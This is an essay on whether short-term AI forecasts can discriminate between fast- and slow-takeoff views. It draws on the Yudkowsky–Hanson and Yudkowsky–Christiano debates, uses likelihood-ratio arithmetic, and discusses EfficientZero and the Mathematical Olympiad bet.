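# Finding short-term predictions that separate rival long-run views of AI

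## What a near-term prediction can show about a long-run view

People who study the future of AI disagree to an unusual degree. Some expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything within a few years, and some of those expect it to kill everyone soon afterwards. Others expect AI to be more like electricity or the personal computer, with large effects that take decades to appear in full and people in charge throughout. Well-informed people hold each of these views, and years of argument have not led them to agree.

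If two views of the next thirty years of AI imply different things about the next two years, the people who hold them can write down their forecasts and see whose came closer, without having to persuade each other first. This is attractive because, on some of these views, the final answer would come too late to be useful. Whether it works depends on exactly what the two people disagree about and how much a given event should count as evidence.

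### Three disagreements

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the best-known dispute is over how abrupt it will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds the fast-takeoff view that the period will be short and abrupt, with little warning in economic or technical trends. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, holds a gradual-progress view, in which change follows visible trends without a sudden break. The two are somewhat closer than these labels suggest, since Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022).

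Christiano expects AI to bring major change this century. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he wrote that weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world before anyone built a powerful one. He and Yudkowsky both disagree with people who think AI will remain an ordinary technology for decades. That is a separate dispute, and its two best-known texts, the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, both appeared in 2025.

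Forecasting researchers have studied how likely a catastrophe is by bringing together groups whose estimates lie far apart. A person's view of takeoff does not determine their estimate, which also depends on what they count as a catastrophe. A 2023 review of an older debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, at first gave the economist Robin Hanson's odds of doom as under 1%. A commenter objected that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. Others pointed out that Hanson and Yudkowsky mean different things by "doom", since some people see a future that belongs to AIs as a disaster and others see it as a success.

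All of these are easy to confuse with the question of when AI will arrive. Hanson, for example, combines a late date with very rapid change, so someone who knew only that he thought AI was far off would guess wrong about the rest of his view. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he expected that, if past trends hold, a transition lasting roughly a decade would come sometime in the next few centuries. After it, the world economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now, as he estimates.

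A dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky involved the same distinction. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In a conversation published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The claim holds if the date of superintelligence is fixed, because a gradual takeoff has to start earlier than an abrupt one. But people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence later than people who expect an abrupt one, so the large impacts they predict also come later, measured from 2021.

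Making the forecast of speed conditional on arrival keeps the questions apart. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson gave odds for the length of that interval, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2100: about 25% that it takes less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. If the interval instead runs from when AI can automate 20% of AI research and development to when it can automate all of it, the same beliefs give 10%, 30% and 70%. The odds differ because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so that progress is already speeding up when the broader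 interval begins.

Separate questions can still be related. For instance, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. But a forecast that settles one question may barely change our views on the others.

### The doubling test

Words like "slow" and "fast" are not much help on their own. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

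In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise precede a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which means growth of a little under 3% a year. Even in a "slow" takeoff, then, the economy would grow more than six times as fast as it does today.

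Christiano expects to see the four-year doubling because he thinks a slightly worse version of a thing is nearly always easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world a great deal. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception. The counterargument he took most seriously was that humans and chimpanzees have fairly similar brains but very different effects on the planet. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building things, whereas developers will optimise their systems for usefulness at every step.

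The test does divide the two men. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden end, with no four-year doubling on the way, and he was happy to defend that. But the test works poorly as a near-term forecast. Growth figures can't distinguish the two views until growth leaves its normal range, and by the time output doubles in a year, the dispute is already settled.

The test also doesn't measure exactly what people want to know. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, because the part of the economy driven by AI starts so small. Suppose everything other than AI produces a constant 100 units a year, while AI produces 0.1 units in the first year and grows fivefold each year. Total output over six years is then 100.1, 100.5, 102.5, 112.5, 162.5 and 412.5. It more than doubles in the last year without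 having doubled before, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast, even though AI output grew by the same factor every year.

### The debate of 2008

Long before Christiano proposed his test, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff, starting on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and continuing in a live debate in 2011. MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in which one AI system becomes far smarter than anything else over weeks or hours. He thought building such a system would take perhaps ten more deep insights, possibly only one or two. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements by many firms that would borrow from each other, so that the whole economy would speed up together and no single project would get far ahead.

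In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without learning from any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his view over Hanson's. Hanson had treated accumulated human knowledge as the great obstacle to rapid gains, but a simple design had played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

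Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one big research gain should not much change an estimate of how AI progresses, just as one big earthquake should not much change an estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. By 2022 he found newer systems reassuring because, as he noted in *Foom Update*, they did essentially nothing to improve themselves and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He called this weak evidence, though, because he thought truly general AI was still a long way off.

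Fourteen years after the debate began, each man could find support for his view in the record. I don't think we need to suspect either of bad faith, because they were looking at different events and neither had said in advance how much such events would count.

The 2023 review tried to score Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions by searching some 700 pages for claims that later events had tested. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts by hand, which Hanson had thought promising and Yudkowsky had thought hopeless. Hanson did better on computing power, which mattered far more over the following decade than Yudkowsky had expected, and on whether AI designs would converge enough for developers to share improvements. Overall, the review put Hanson slightly ahead, but commenters promptly disputed the scoring. One thought Yudkowsky should get the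 point about sharing what AI systems have learned, and another thought Hanson should get the point about the importance of human knowledge, which the review had left open.

### How much an event counts

The review used a sensible rule, which was to ask which view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. The likelihood ratio makes that rule exact. It is the probability of the observed event under one view divided by its probability under the rival view.

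Suppose view A gives an event a 60% chance and view B gives it 30%. If the event happens, the odds of A against B double, because A gave it twice the probability that B did. An observer who began at even odds moves to two to one, or 67% for A. An observer who began at ten to one in favour of B still favours B, but only by five to one. Each doubling is one bit of evidence. If both views had given the event 60%, its occurrence would not change the odds, even if it was startling and one side had made a point of predicting it.

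If the event doesn't happen, the odds move towards B by a factor of 1.75, or about 0.8 of a bit, because B gave that outcome 70% and A gave it 40%. If A's 60% is right, the average gain for A is therefore 0.6 × 1 minus 0.4 × 0.8, or a little under 0.3 of a bit, compared with the one bit A gains when the event happens. Even with forecasts as far apart as 60% and 30%, an observer who started undecided would need about a dozen independent questions like this one to reach odds of ten to one.

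In the dispute over AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, and that he lost money betting against how fast it improved. His claim could still hold, because an event can be unlikely on both views and still favour one of them. If his view had given the event a 10% chance and Hanson's had given it 2%, it would provide more than two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson's earthquake reply amounts to the claim that the two probabilities were close together. But the percentages here are invented, because nobody wrote down the real ones before the event, so each man could choose numbers that suited him afterwards.

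A forecast can test two long-run views only if they give it different probabilities, and such forecasts are harder to find than one might expect. For example, the gradual-progress view seems to predict that weaker AI systems will come before stronger ones. Finding such precursors would not favor that view, because Yudkowsky has said that people are guaranteed to be able to find some in hindsight whatever happens.

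The question must also resolve soon and clearly. Christiano's doubling test is fairly clear but resolves too late. Many claims from the 2008 debate can be checked sooner but don't resolve clearly. For example, people disagree about what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, shows about how many insights AI progress requires. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view, while a commenter on the review saw mostly a simple design with much more computing power.

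Finally, the difference between the forecasts has to follow from the long-run views themselves, not from what one party knows or believes about another subject. Yudkowsky has said, seriously according to Alexander, that ordinary people may never get to buy a self-driving car because AI could destroy the world first. He and Christiano might well disagree about when those cars will go on sale, but much of the disagreement would come from Yudkowsky's low opinion of how quickly governments approve things. He could lose a bet on the date because a regulator acted quickly, and his view of takeoff would be unaffected. Similarly, a forecaster who has heard a laboratory's unpublished results may win a bet about next month's model but be no better at predicting the next thirty years.

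Hanson once tried to meet all of these requirements. Yudkowsky had asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending", and Hanson proposed counting citations. Citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way in most research fields, so if progress in machine learning came in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually lumpy too. The data already existed, and Hanson expected to find nothing unusual. Within days he added that Yudkowsky's view could survive that result if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, because every field would then show the same distribution however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this unlikely, but an ordinary distribution would refute Yudkowsky only if Hanson was right about that too.

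## 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano look for something to bet on

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano began arguing about takeoff on a chat server, and they continued on and off until late November. Several others joined in, including Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of advanced AI for Open Philanthropy, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI. The logs appeared online soon afterwards, and the two kept arguing in the comments. They spent many hours looking for an event in the next few years on which their forecasts differed. They agreed on one bet, about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

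Yudkowsky and Christiano were both comfortable assigning probabilities to uncertain events, and each thought the other was badly wrong about the most important question in the field. If it were easy to find short-term predictions on which they disagreed, they should have found many.

### Christiano's offer

The search began with a claim by Yudkowsky that irritated Christiano. Yudkowsky had written that the people persuaded by Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds were the same sort of people who had been taken by surprise by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought this was false. AlphaGo had not surprised him much, and GPT-3 seemed closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He also thought Yudkowsky couldn't say such things without having made some kind of prediction himself. So he offered to bet on any topic in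 AI, science or technology, and to let Yudkowsky choose it.

The offer rested on an argument about where beliefs about AGI come from. Christiano's come from general beliefs about technology. He is surprised by a giant jump when many people have been making slow, steady progress on a problem, and he thinks many people usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. These beliefs apply just as well to next year's translation software as to AGI. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky thinks a new idea from nowhere will overtake all the big laboratories on the way to AGI, he should give a decent chance to the same thing happening to Google in translation. If Yudkowsky thinks translation is a bad comparison, he should be able to name a better one for them to bet on.

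Christiano listed the areas where he expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky would predict too many breaks in measurable trends, too little growth in spending on AI, and too large a lead for DeepMind over its rivals. He also thought Yudkowsky would underrate how reliably AI profits come from areas that were already nearly as profitable. He would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out roughly as good as his own where the two differed.

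Christiano allowed that he and Yudkowsky might agree about everything until AGI arrived, though he doubted it. In that case, he argued, Yudkowsky shouldn't point out in five years how much the world looked as he had predicted. This seems hard to dispute, because someone who avoids the risk of losing by declining to make a distinct forecast can't later claim to have won.

### The destination and the path

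Yudkowsky's best answer is that he never claimed to know the path. Bensinger later compared the position to spaceflight. Someone who knows physics can predict that people will one day be able to send a probe to the Moon, but physics is much less help in predicting which year they will do it or what rockets will be capable of in five years. Those details depend on who gets money and what they happen to try. Yudkowsky similarly thought that an AI well short of AGI might be able to prove a famous theorem, but that perhaps nobody with such an AI would get around to it.

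Yudkowsky also denied that AGI has to be the culmination of earlier AI. His example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. A historian looking back can fit the aeroplane and its predecessors into a grand account of travel and industry, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone alive at the time could have seen it coming by studying the travel business.

He expected AGI to be abrupt in the same way, by analogy with a nuclear pile, where each neutron leads on average to some number of new neutrons. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies away, but if it is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. If AI that improves AI has a similar threshold, engineers could make steady progress for years and see little of the eventual effect until they crossed it.

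Cotra replied that the Wright brothers fit Christiano's view well. Their aeroplane was a sudden advance in powered flight, which very few people were working on, but it did not suddenly reduce the cost of travelling a mile, which a great many people were working on. Aircraft needed years of further investment before they changed travel. Christiano would say that AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, and that it wasn't immediately a huge deal either. Bensinger objected that how much a prototype can do depends on the physics involved. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities even though they were crude compared with later ones.

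Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, made perhaps the best argument for Christiano's side. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems were improving AI, but he doubted that a single discovery would produce an unprecedented leap in performance at just that moment. Such leaps are very rare among the technologies people have already explored, including computer science, so a forecast that adds one to the acceleration should get a much lower probability than a forecast of acceleration alone.

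The two disagree about AGI itself. But Yudkowsky can believe everything above and still expect an uneventful 2023, so it is unclear whether anyone could test his view at all. He was fairly open about this, explaining that when he said the final stage might begin in 2022, he was expressing his ignorance and contradicting people who were sure it wouldn't.

### Why they found so few bets

Yudkowsky thought it was hard to find a bet because his and Christiano's views predicted much the same thing for the next few years. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually end the world smoothly. Both men knew the research on superforecasters, and both would forecast the near future by extending whatever straight-line trends they could find.

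Yudkowsky imagined how an attempt to agree on a bet would fail. Suppose AI had been taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman level on successive tasks. Yudkowsky would see this trend as support for his view, since it suggests that the last such step will be quick. But Christiano, seeing the same data, would predict that the trend would continue. Yudkowsky would protest that someone who believed in gradual progress should have expected the time to stay constant, and Christiano would laugh and say he was allowed to follow trends. They would then have nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested that they might do better if neither could look at the graph and both had to work from two early data points. This was sensible, because general beliefs matter more when data are scarce, but it required subjects that neither of them already knew about, and they didn't pursue it.

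They also cared about different quantities. Christiano wanted to bet on revenue because it is a fairly good general measure of whether an AI system is a big deal, and it would spare them from arguing each time about whether anyone had really tried to solve the problem before. Yudkowsky thought that, because of regulation, what a technology earned no longer reflected what it could do. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would change very little. Near the end of their first conversation, Christiano said this was the main thing he had learned. Yudkowsky thought someone unknown could suddenly produce a model that ended the world, but he didn't expect such a person to make a fortune with one. That ruled out most of the bets Christiano had in mind.

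Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would grow smoothly or in jumps. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Each of them then found a reason why the bet would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might take a long time to adopt even a tool that had improved suddenly, and competition might keep earnings low however useful the tool became.

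They came closer to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI was allowed to drive freely. But he worried that existing self-driving technology might earn $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche, and that chatbots might already have passed $1 billion in China. They never agreed on terms. It isn't clear how much they would have learned from a bet anyway, since Christiano thought the spread of such chatbots would depend mainly on social attitudes, and Yudkowsky thought regulators were holding back the cars.

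Measuring capability instead of money raised other problems. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued in the comments that the smooth lines were the wrong thing to look at. GPT-3 had continued a steady trend in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but Branwen asked who had said in 2018 which new abilities would appear at which point on that line. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game in which the abilities people care about arrive in jumps, someone points to a smooth underlying line, and everyone concludes that AGI will be smooth as well. Christiano answered that he would happily forecast abilities too if somebody stated one precisely. Yudkowsky conceded that this was hard. He could say that GPT-3 had become useful without retraining, but such statements are no good for betting, and the right milestone is much easier to pick out afterwards.

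Each man also thought his own view was the ordinary one and the other should be making the bold predictions. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to write down his view of the next five years and take credit for whatever came true, whether or not anyone had disagreed. He especially wanted forecasts that no ordinary superforecaster would make, because a world of such orderly trends seemed strange to him. Christiano didn't think he had any. "My predictions all feel boring to me," he wrote. He thought Yudkowsky held the strange view, in which crazy things happen at the end but never beforehand.

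Christiano's one bold forecast was that Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, would do worse than other companies exposed to AI because competitors would reduce its profit margins. He had already moved money from Nvidia into other semiconductor companies and gained less as a result, since they had risen 50% over the previous year and Nvidia had risen 70%. He liked the bet even more for the following year. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast. Nvidia's shares later rose enormously, so Christiano was wrong, but by his own rule Yudkowsky can't take any credit for that. A mistake about one company's margins also doesn't reveal much about takeoff.

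### Cotra's basket

Cotra proposed a bet that would avoid several of these problems. They would take a number of AI benchmarks and look at how performance on each had improved as models grew. Christiano would extrapolate those trends to predict roughly how well a model ten times larger would do. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to break such trends from time to time, so he could bet that more than an agreed number of them would break upward within two or three years. Cotra thought they could find someone else to choose the benchmarks.

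This approach has several advantages. It doesn't depend on revenue or regulators, and it doesn't require Yudkowsky to know which trend will break. With many measures, one lucky guess would matter less.

Yudkowsky agreed with the idea in broad principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a break and what probabilities they would each assign. His more interesting objection was that a trend is more likely to continue, at least for its next step, if people can benchmark it. Developers aim at the benchmarks, so the scores keep rising even if they no longer reflect the ability that people care about. He thought human judges would be harder to fool, and Cotra had suggested betting on how much sense language models seemed to make to people. But he expected that to be much harder to measure.

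So Yudkowsky was most inclined to make the same forecasts as Christiano on the best-defined questions. He thought a portfolio of trends would show their disagreement better than any single trend, but he predicted that as soon as anyone asked for numbers, he and Christiano would each look up the historical rate of breaks and claim it as his own forecast. Christiano said he was willing to bet on AI topics even if Yudkowsky simply copied the superforecasters, and Shulman pointed them to the AI tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Yudkowsky, already feeling harried from answering several people at once, then had to leave for lunch, and nobody drew up the list of benchmarks.

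I don't know whether the bet would have worked, but it's a pity they didn't try it. If they had both looked up the same rate and given the same number, they would at least have known that they agreed. Instead, Christiano continued to doubt Yudkowsky's prediction that they would agree.

### Arguing over a few percent

Many of the differences they did find were between small probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks surprising things happen fairly often, and Christiano thinks they happen rarely. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky might give some startling event a 20% chance, while he himself would give it 5%. They could collect five such events, and if none of them happened, Christiano would earn some credit.

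Christiano gave a more careful version while they were discussing the Olympiad. Suppose he gives an event a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 12%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.88, or about 1.09 in Christiano's favor, which is very weak evidence. But suppose they make eight such bets on unrelated events and none of the events happens. Christiano gave that outcome a 72% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 36%, so the combined ratio is about 2, which is one bit of evidence for Christiano.

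If exactly one of the eight events happens, that event favors Yudkowsky three to one, but the seven that don't happen reduce his advantage to a factor of about 1.6, close to Christiano's rough figure of 1.5. If two happen, his advantage is a factor of more than five.

Suppose Christiano's 4% is exactly right. Each question then provides, on average, a little under 0.06 bits of evidence in his favour, because an occasional large loss partly offsets the many small gains. It would take nearly sixty independent questions to move an undecided observer to ten to one in his favour. Independence is hard to achieve with questions about AI, since one new method could settle several at once.

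Yudkowsky likewise wrote that even if progress is jerky, it has to look smooth almost all of the time. Christiano's view would gain a little evidence in most weeks, and Yudkowsky's would gain back more once every year or two. That seems right, and it means that if progress is jerky, an observer who stopped counting after a few quiet months would rate Christiano's view too highly.

### Near misses

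They also considered events that would make one of them feel he was living in the other's world. Yudkowsky said the world would look a little more like Christiano's if companies began spending more than $50 billion to train a model, and much more like it at $10 trillion. He would say the same if fairly good programmers came to earn $20 million a year. Christiano suggested that the world economy might grow by 10% in a year before the end, though he said Yudkowsky couldn't win that bet until doom. Yudkowsky noticed that these were all ways for Christiano to win, and that Christiano wasn't committed to any of them happening soon.

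Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that could favour him and mentioned a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Such a proof would be an astonishing feat but would earn almost nothing. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky might put it above 90%. Yudkowsky wouldn't commit himself. He was mainly confident that AI would not raise growth that far before the world ended, and much less sure about the proof. Christiano soon had doubts too, because 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first.

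If Christiano had fixed his forecast at one third and Yudkowsky his at, say, 80%, a proof that came before the growth would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.4, or a little over one bit. But Yudkowsky never gave a figure, and Christiano's second thoughts suggest that he would have raised his own. Without agreed numbers, such a proof would still favour Yudkowsky, but by an unknown amount.

Their most promising idea for a bet was about how much a single invention can achieve. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power, and that smaller jumps would surprise him as the field grew. Yudkowsky thought he would very likely win a bet on that. He asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Christiano doubted that it would qualify, then looked at the original paper.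 The gain seemed equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power for translating English into German, and about a tenfold increase for English into French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view.

Christiano said that if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory by a factor of ten on translation in the following year, that would count significantly against his view. Yudkowsky said he was becoming optimistic that they had found out what Christiano's view ruled out. But a fair test needed a crowded field in which someone had measured old and new methods at equal cost, and they doubted that companies would publish such comparisons for their most expensive models. They agreed to return to the question later.

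They made somewhat more progress on past events, where they could look up the answers. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs had been about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. After recalculating in the same conversation, he settled on about ten, which he admitted was a lot more. Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning before its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Within days, readers checked written forecasts from the time and found that two forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65%. Both errors had made the speaker's own view look better.

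### EfficientZero

On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up a new paper on EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero, an earlier program of a similar kind, had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like a straightforward falsification of Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

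One reason was that the two numbers differed by a factor of 2,000, although he warned that MuZero had ended up playing better and that he didn't know how many frames it would have needed just to match EfficientZero. Another was that he considered programs like MuZero, which learn by trial and reward and plan ahead, the nearest thing to a path towards AGI. DeepMind had also put substantial effort into MuZero, so if a newcomer could leap far ahead of it, he thought the same might happen at the last step before AGI.

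Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, found from the paper's headline result that EfficientZero had scored about 2.7 or 2.8 times as high as the previous best program given the same amount of play. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores means little, and that they needed to know how much more play the older methods would need to catch up. He wrote to the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not measured this. Gwern estimated from a graph that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

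A fourfold gain was far smaller than a 2,000-fold one, and Christiano did not think it counted against him. MuZero had never been the best program at learning from so little play, and DeepMind didn't seem to have designed it for that. The previous record belonged to SPR, a program from a small academic group. He guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. EfficientZero also got much of its advantage from combining MuZero's method of planning ahead with SPR's richer way of predicting what would happen next in the game. Anyone willing to do the difficult work of rebuilding MuZero could have expected a large gain.

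He said that if DeepMind had tried at least as hard as the new team to learn these games from so few frames, and had made little progress, he would have given a newcomer only a 10% to 20% chance of big progress. EfficientZero would then have been evidence against his view, though it would not have refuted it.

The others pressed him on this point. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the paper's main trick was so obvious that she couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't used it. Richard Ngo, another participant, argued that DeepMind considered both Atari and efficient learning important for reaching AGI. If progress is smooth because people work directly towards AGI, then DeepMind's neglect of this problem counted against Christiano's view. Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours was not a very interesting problem and had almost no economic value.

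Christiano was excusing the jump on the grounds that few people had worked on the problem. Yudkowsky's strongest point was his reply that the last step before AGI could also come as a jump if few people had worked on it. Christiano agreed that much of his view depended on this. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from an area with more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and language modelling was already far more crowded than Atari.

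Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would seriously challenge Christiano's view before AGI was obviously near. Christiano said it would be a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. He was betting that it wouldn't, because much larger and better-funded teams were working on robots. He didn't define "big" or "uncrowded", and he said that they would have to put numbers on both.

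Yudkowsky complained that whenever he looked for an event on which Christiano had strong opinions, he was told that the present world was too unlike the future that Christiano's view described. The complaint has some merit. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the same objection applied to the evidence for gradual progress, since most of the smooth graphs cited for it also come from fields that weren't very profitable. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance than keep arguing this way.

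Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, read the exchange and was puzzled that the argument had continued after the estimate fell to fourfold. He had thought Yudkowsky was claiming an improvement of tenfold or more. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of improvement in software and did not contradict Christiano's view at all.

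Later in November, Christiano claimed some credit because the gain had turned out much smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had published similar results immediately after their discussion, and DeepMind had apparently never cared much about this measure. He said that if only one of these things had been true, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He said he had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for how authors make their results sound exciting.

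Both called it a small piece of evidence to be added to many others, but it is the clearest case in the exchange of an event shifting their views in the same direction. For that to happen, they had to learn how fast the field had been improving, how many people worked in it and what DeepMind had tried privately. They learned most of this after Yudkowsky had said what he thought the result meant.

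### Who had avoided betting?

People kept arguing about who was to blame for the search for bets producing so little. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, later wrote that Christiano's efforts to get Yudkowsky to bet had achieved little or nothing. Turner thought the Olympiad bet was weak and had little to do with the real dispute, but Christiano's readiness to bet had made Turner take him much more seriously.

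Bensinger said that this was unfair, because Christiano was the one who claimed to know a lot about the path. Yudkowsky had repeatedly invited Christiano to list specific things that smooth progress would bring, and would have bet, at least weakly, against the list as a whole. Someone who finds the future hard to predict should expect at least one forecast in a long, precise list to be wrong. Turner replied that under this plan only Christiano would have to make predictions that could prove wrong, and Yudkowsky would judge the result by a standard known only to himself.

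The logs give some support to each of them. Yudkowsky said he might agree to a bet in which Christiano described how Codex would develop and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else". Christiano did not accept. He wanted to bet on whether some number would be above or below a threshold, because only big upward jumps would surprise him more than they surprised Yudkowsky. But Christiano also repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to choose the question, and Yudkowsky usually answered by asking for Christiano's forecasts or saying that the future is hard to predict.

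A person can express ignorance as a probability, which can then be scored like any other forecast. Suppose Christiano is 80% sure that next year's revenue from some product will fall within a certain range, and Yudkowsky, who is less sure of everything, gives that range 50%. If the figure lands inside, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 in Christiano's favour. If it lands outside, the ratio is 2.5 in Yudkowsky's favour, although he never said where it would land. Christiano had made much the same point about EfficientZero when he said that whether the result favoured Yudkowsky depended on exactly how uncertain Yudkowsky was. Yudkowsky had often said that he wouldn't be surprised by something, but he had much less often given a probability for it.

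Another commenter objected to Yudkowsky's claim that he had come off better than Hanson in their old debate, and demanded that people show properly scored forecasts before talking about their track records. Bensinger thought this went too far. He estimated that even a hundred forecasts about AI benchmarks over ten years would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about who reasons well about AGI. But he and Yudkowsky believed that nobody could forecast the detailed progress of AI very well, so they would both change their minds a good deal if someone did it amazingly well for years. Christiano could have tried to do this without Yudkowsky making any forecasts himself.

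## 2022 to 2025: the Mathematical Olympiad bet and other public wagers

In February 2022, shortly after OpenAI published a post about solving formal mathematics problems, Christiano wrote up the one bet that had come out of the 2021 conversations. His post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), gives both forecasts and explains how he would change his mind if he lost.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and can score up to 42 points. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, under roughly the same time limits. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

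Christiano also put less than 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

Christiano made two forecasts because a machine could win gold by luck. Solving four problems is sometimes enough for gold, and over four contests one set of problems was fairly likely to suit a computer. He was more confident that the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method, would stay out of reach. A commenter who had won a silver medal in 2016 thought the two events differed in likelihood even more than Christiano's forecasts implied. In 2015, for example, specialised software might have scored 35 points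 with no hope of solving problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

Another commenter warned that a problem can be very hard for people but easy for a machine, and Christiano agreed. He guessed there was about a 10% chance that one such type, an inequality in three variables, would appear in the hardest position in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Those guesses alone implied a chance of about 5%, higher than his forecast of 4%. He left the forecast unchanged and said it would be fair to count it against him if he lost that way.

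### What each result would be worth

Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano decided to treat as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If no AI did, it would be 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano. Both men thought it much more likely that no AI would win gold. Whichever forecast was right, the man who made it could expect to gain only 0.04 or 0.05 bits, so they had little reason to expect much evidence from the bet.

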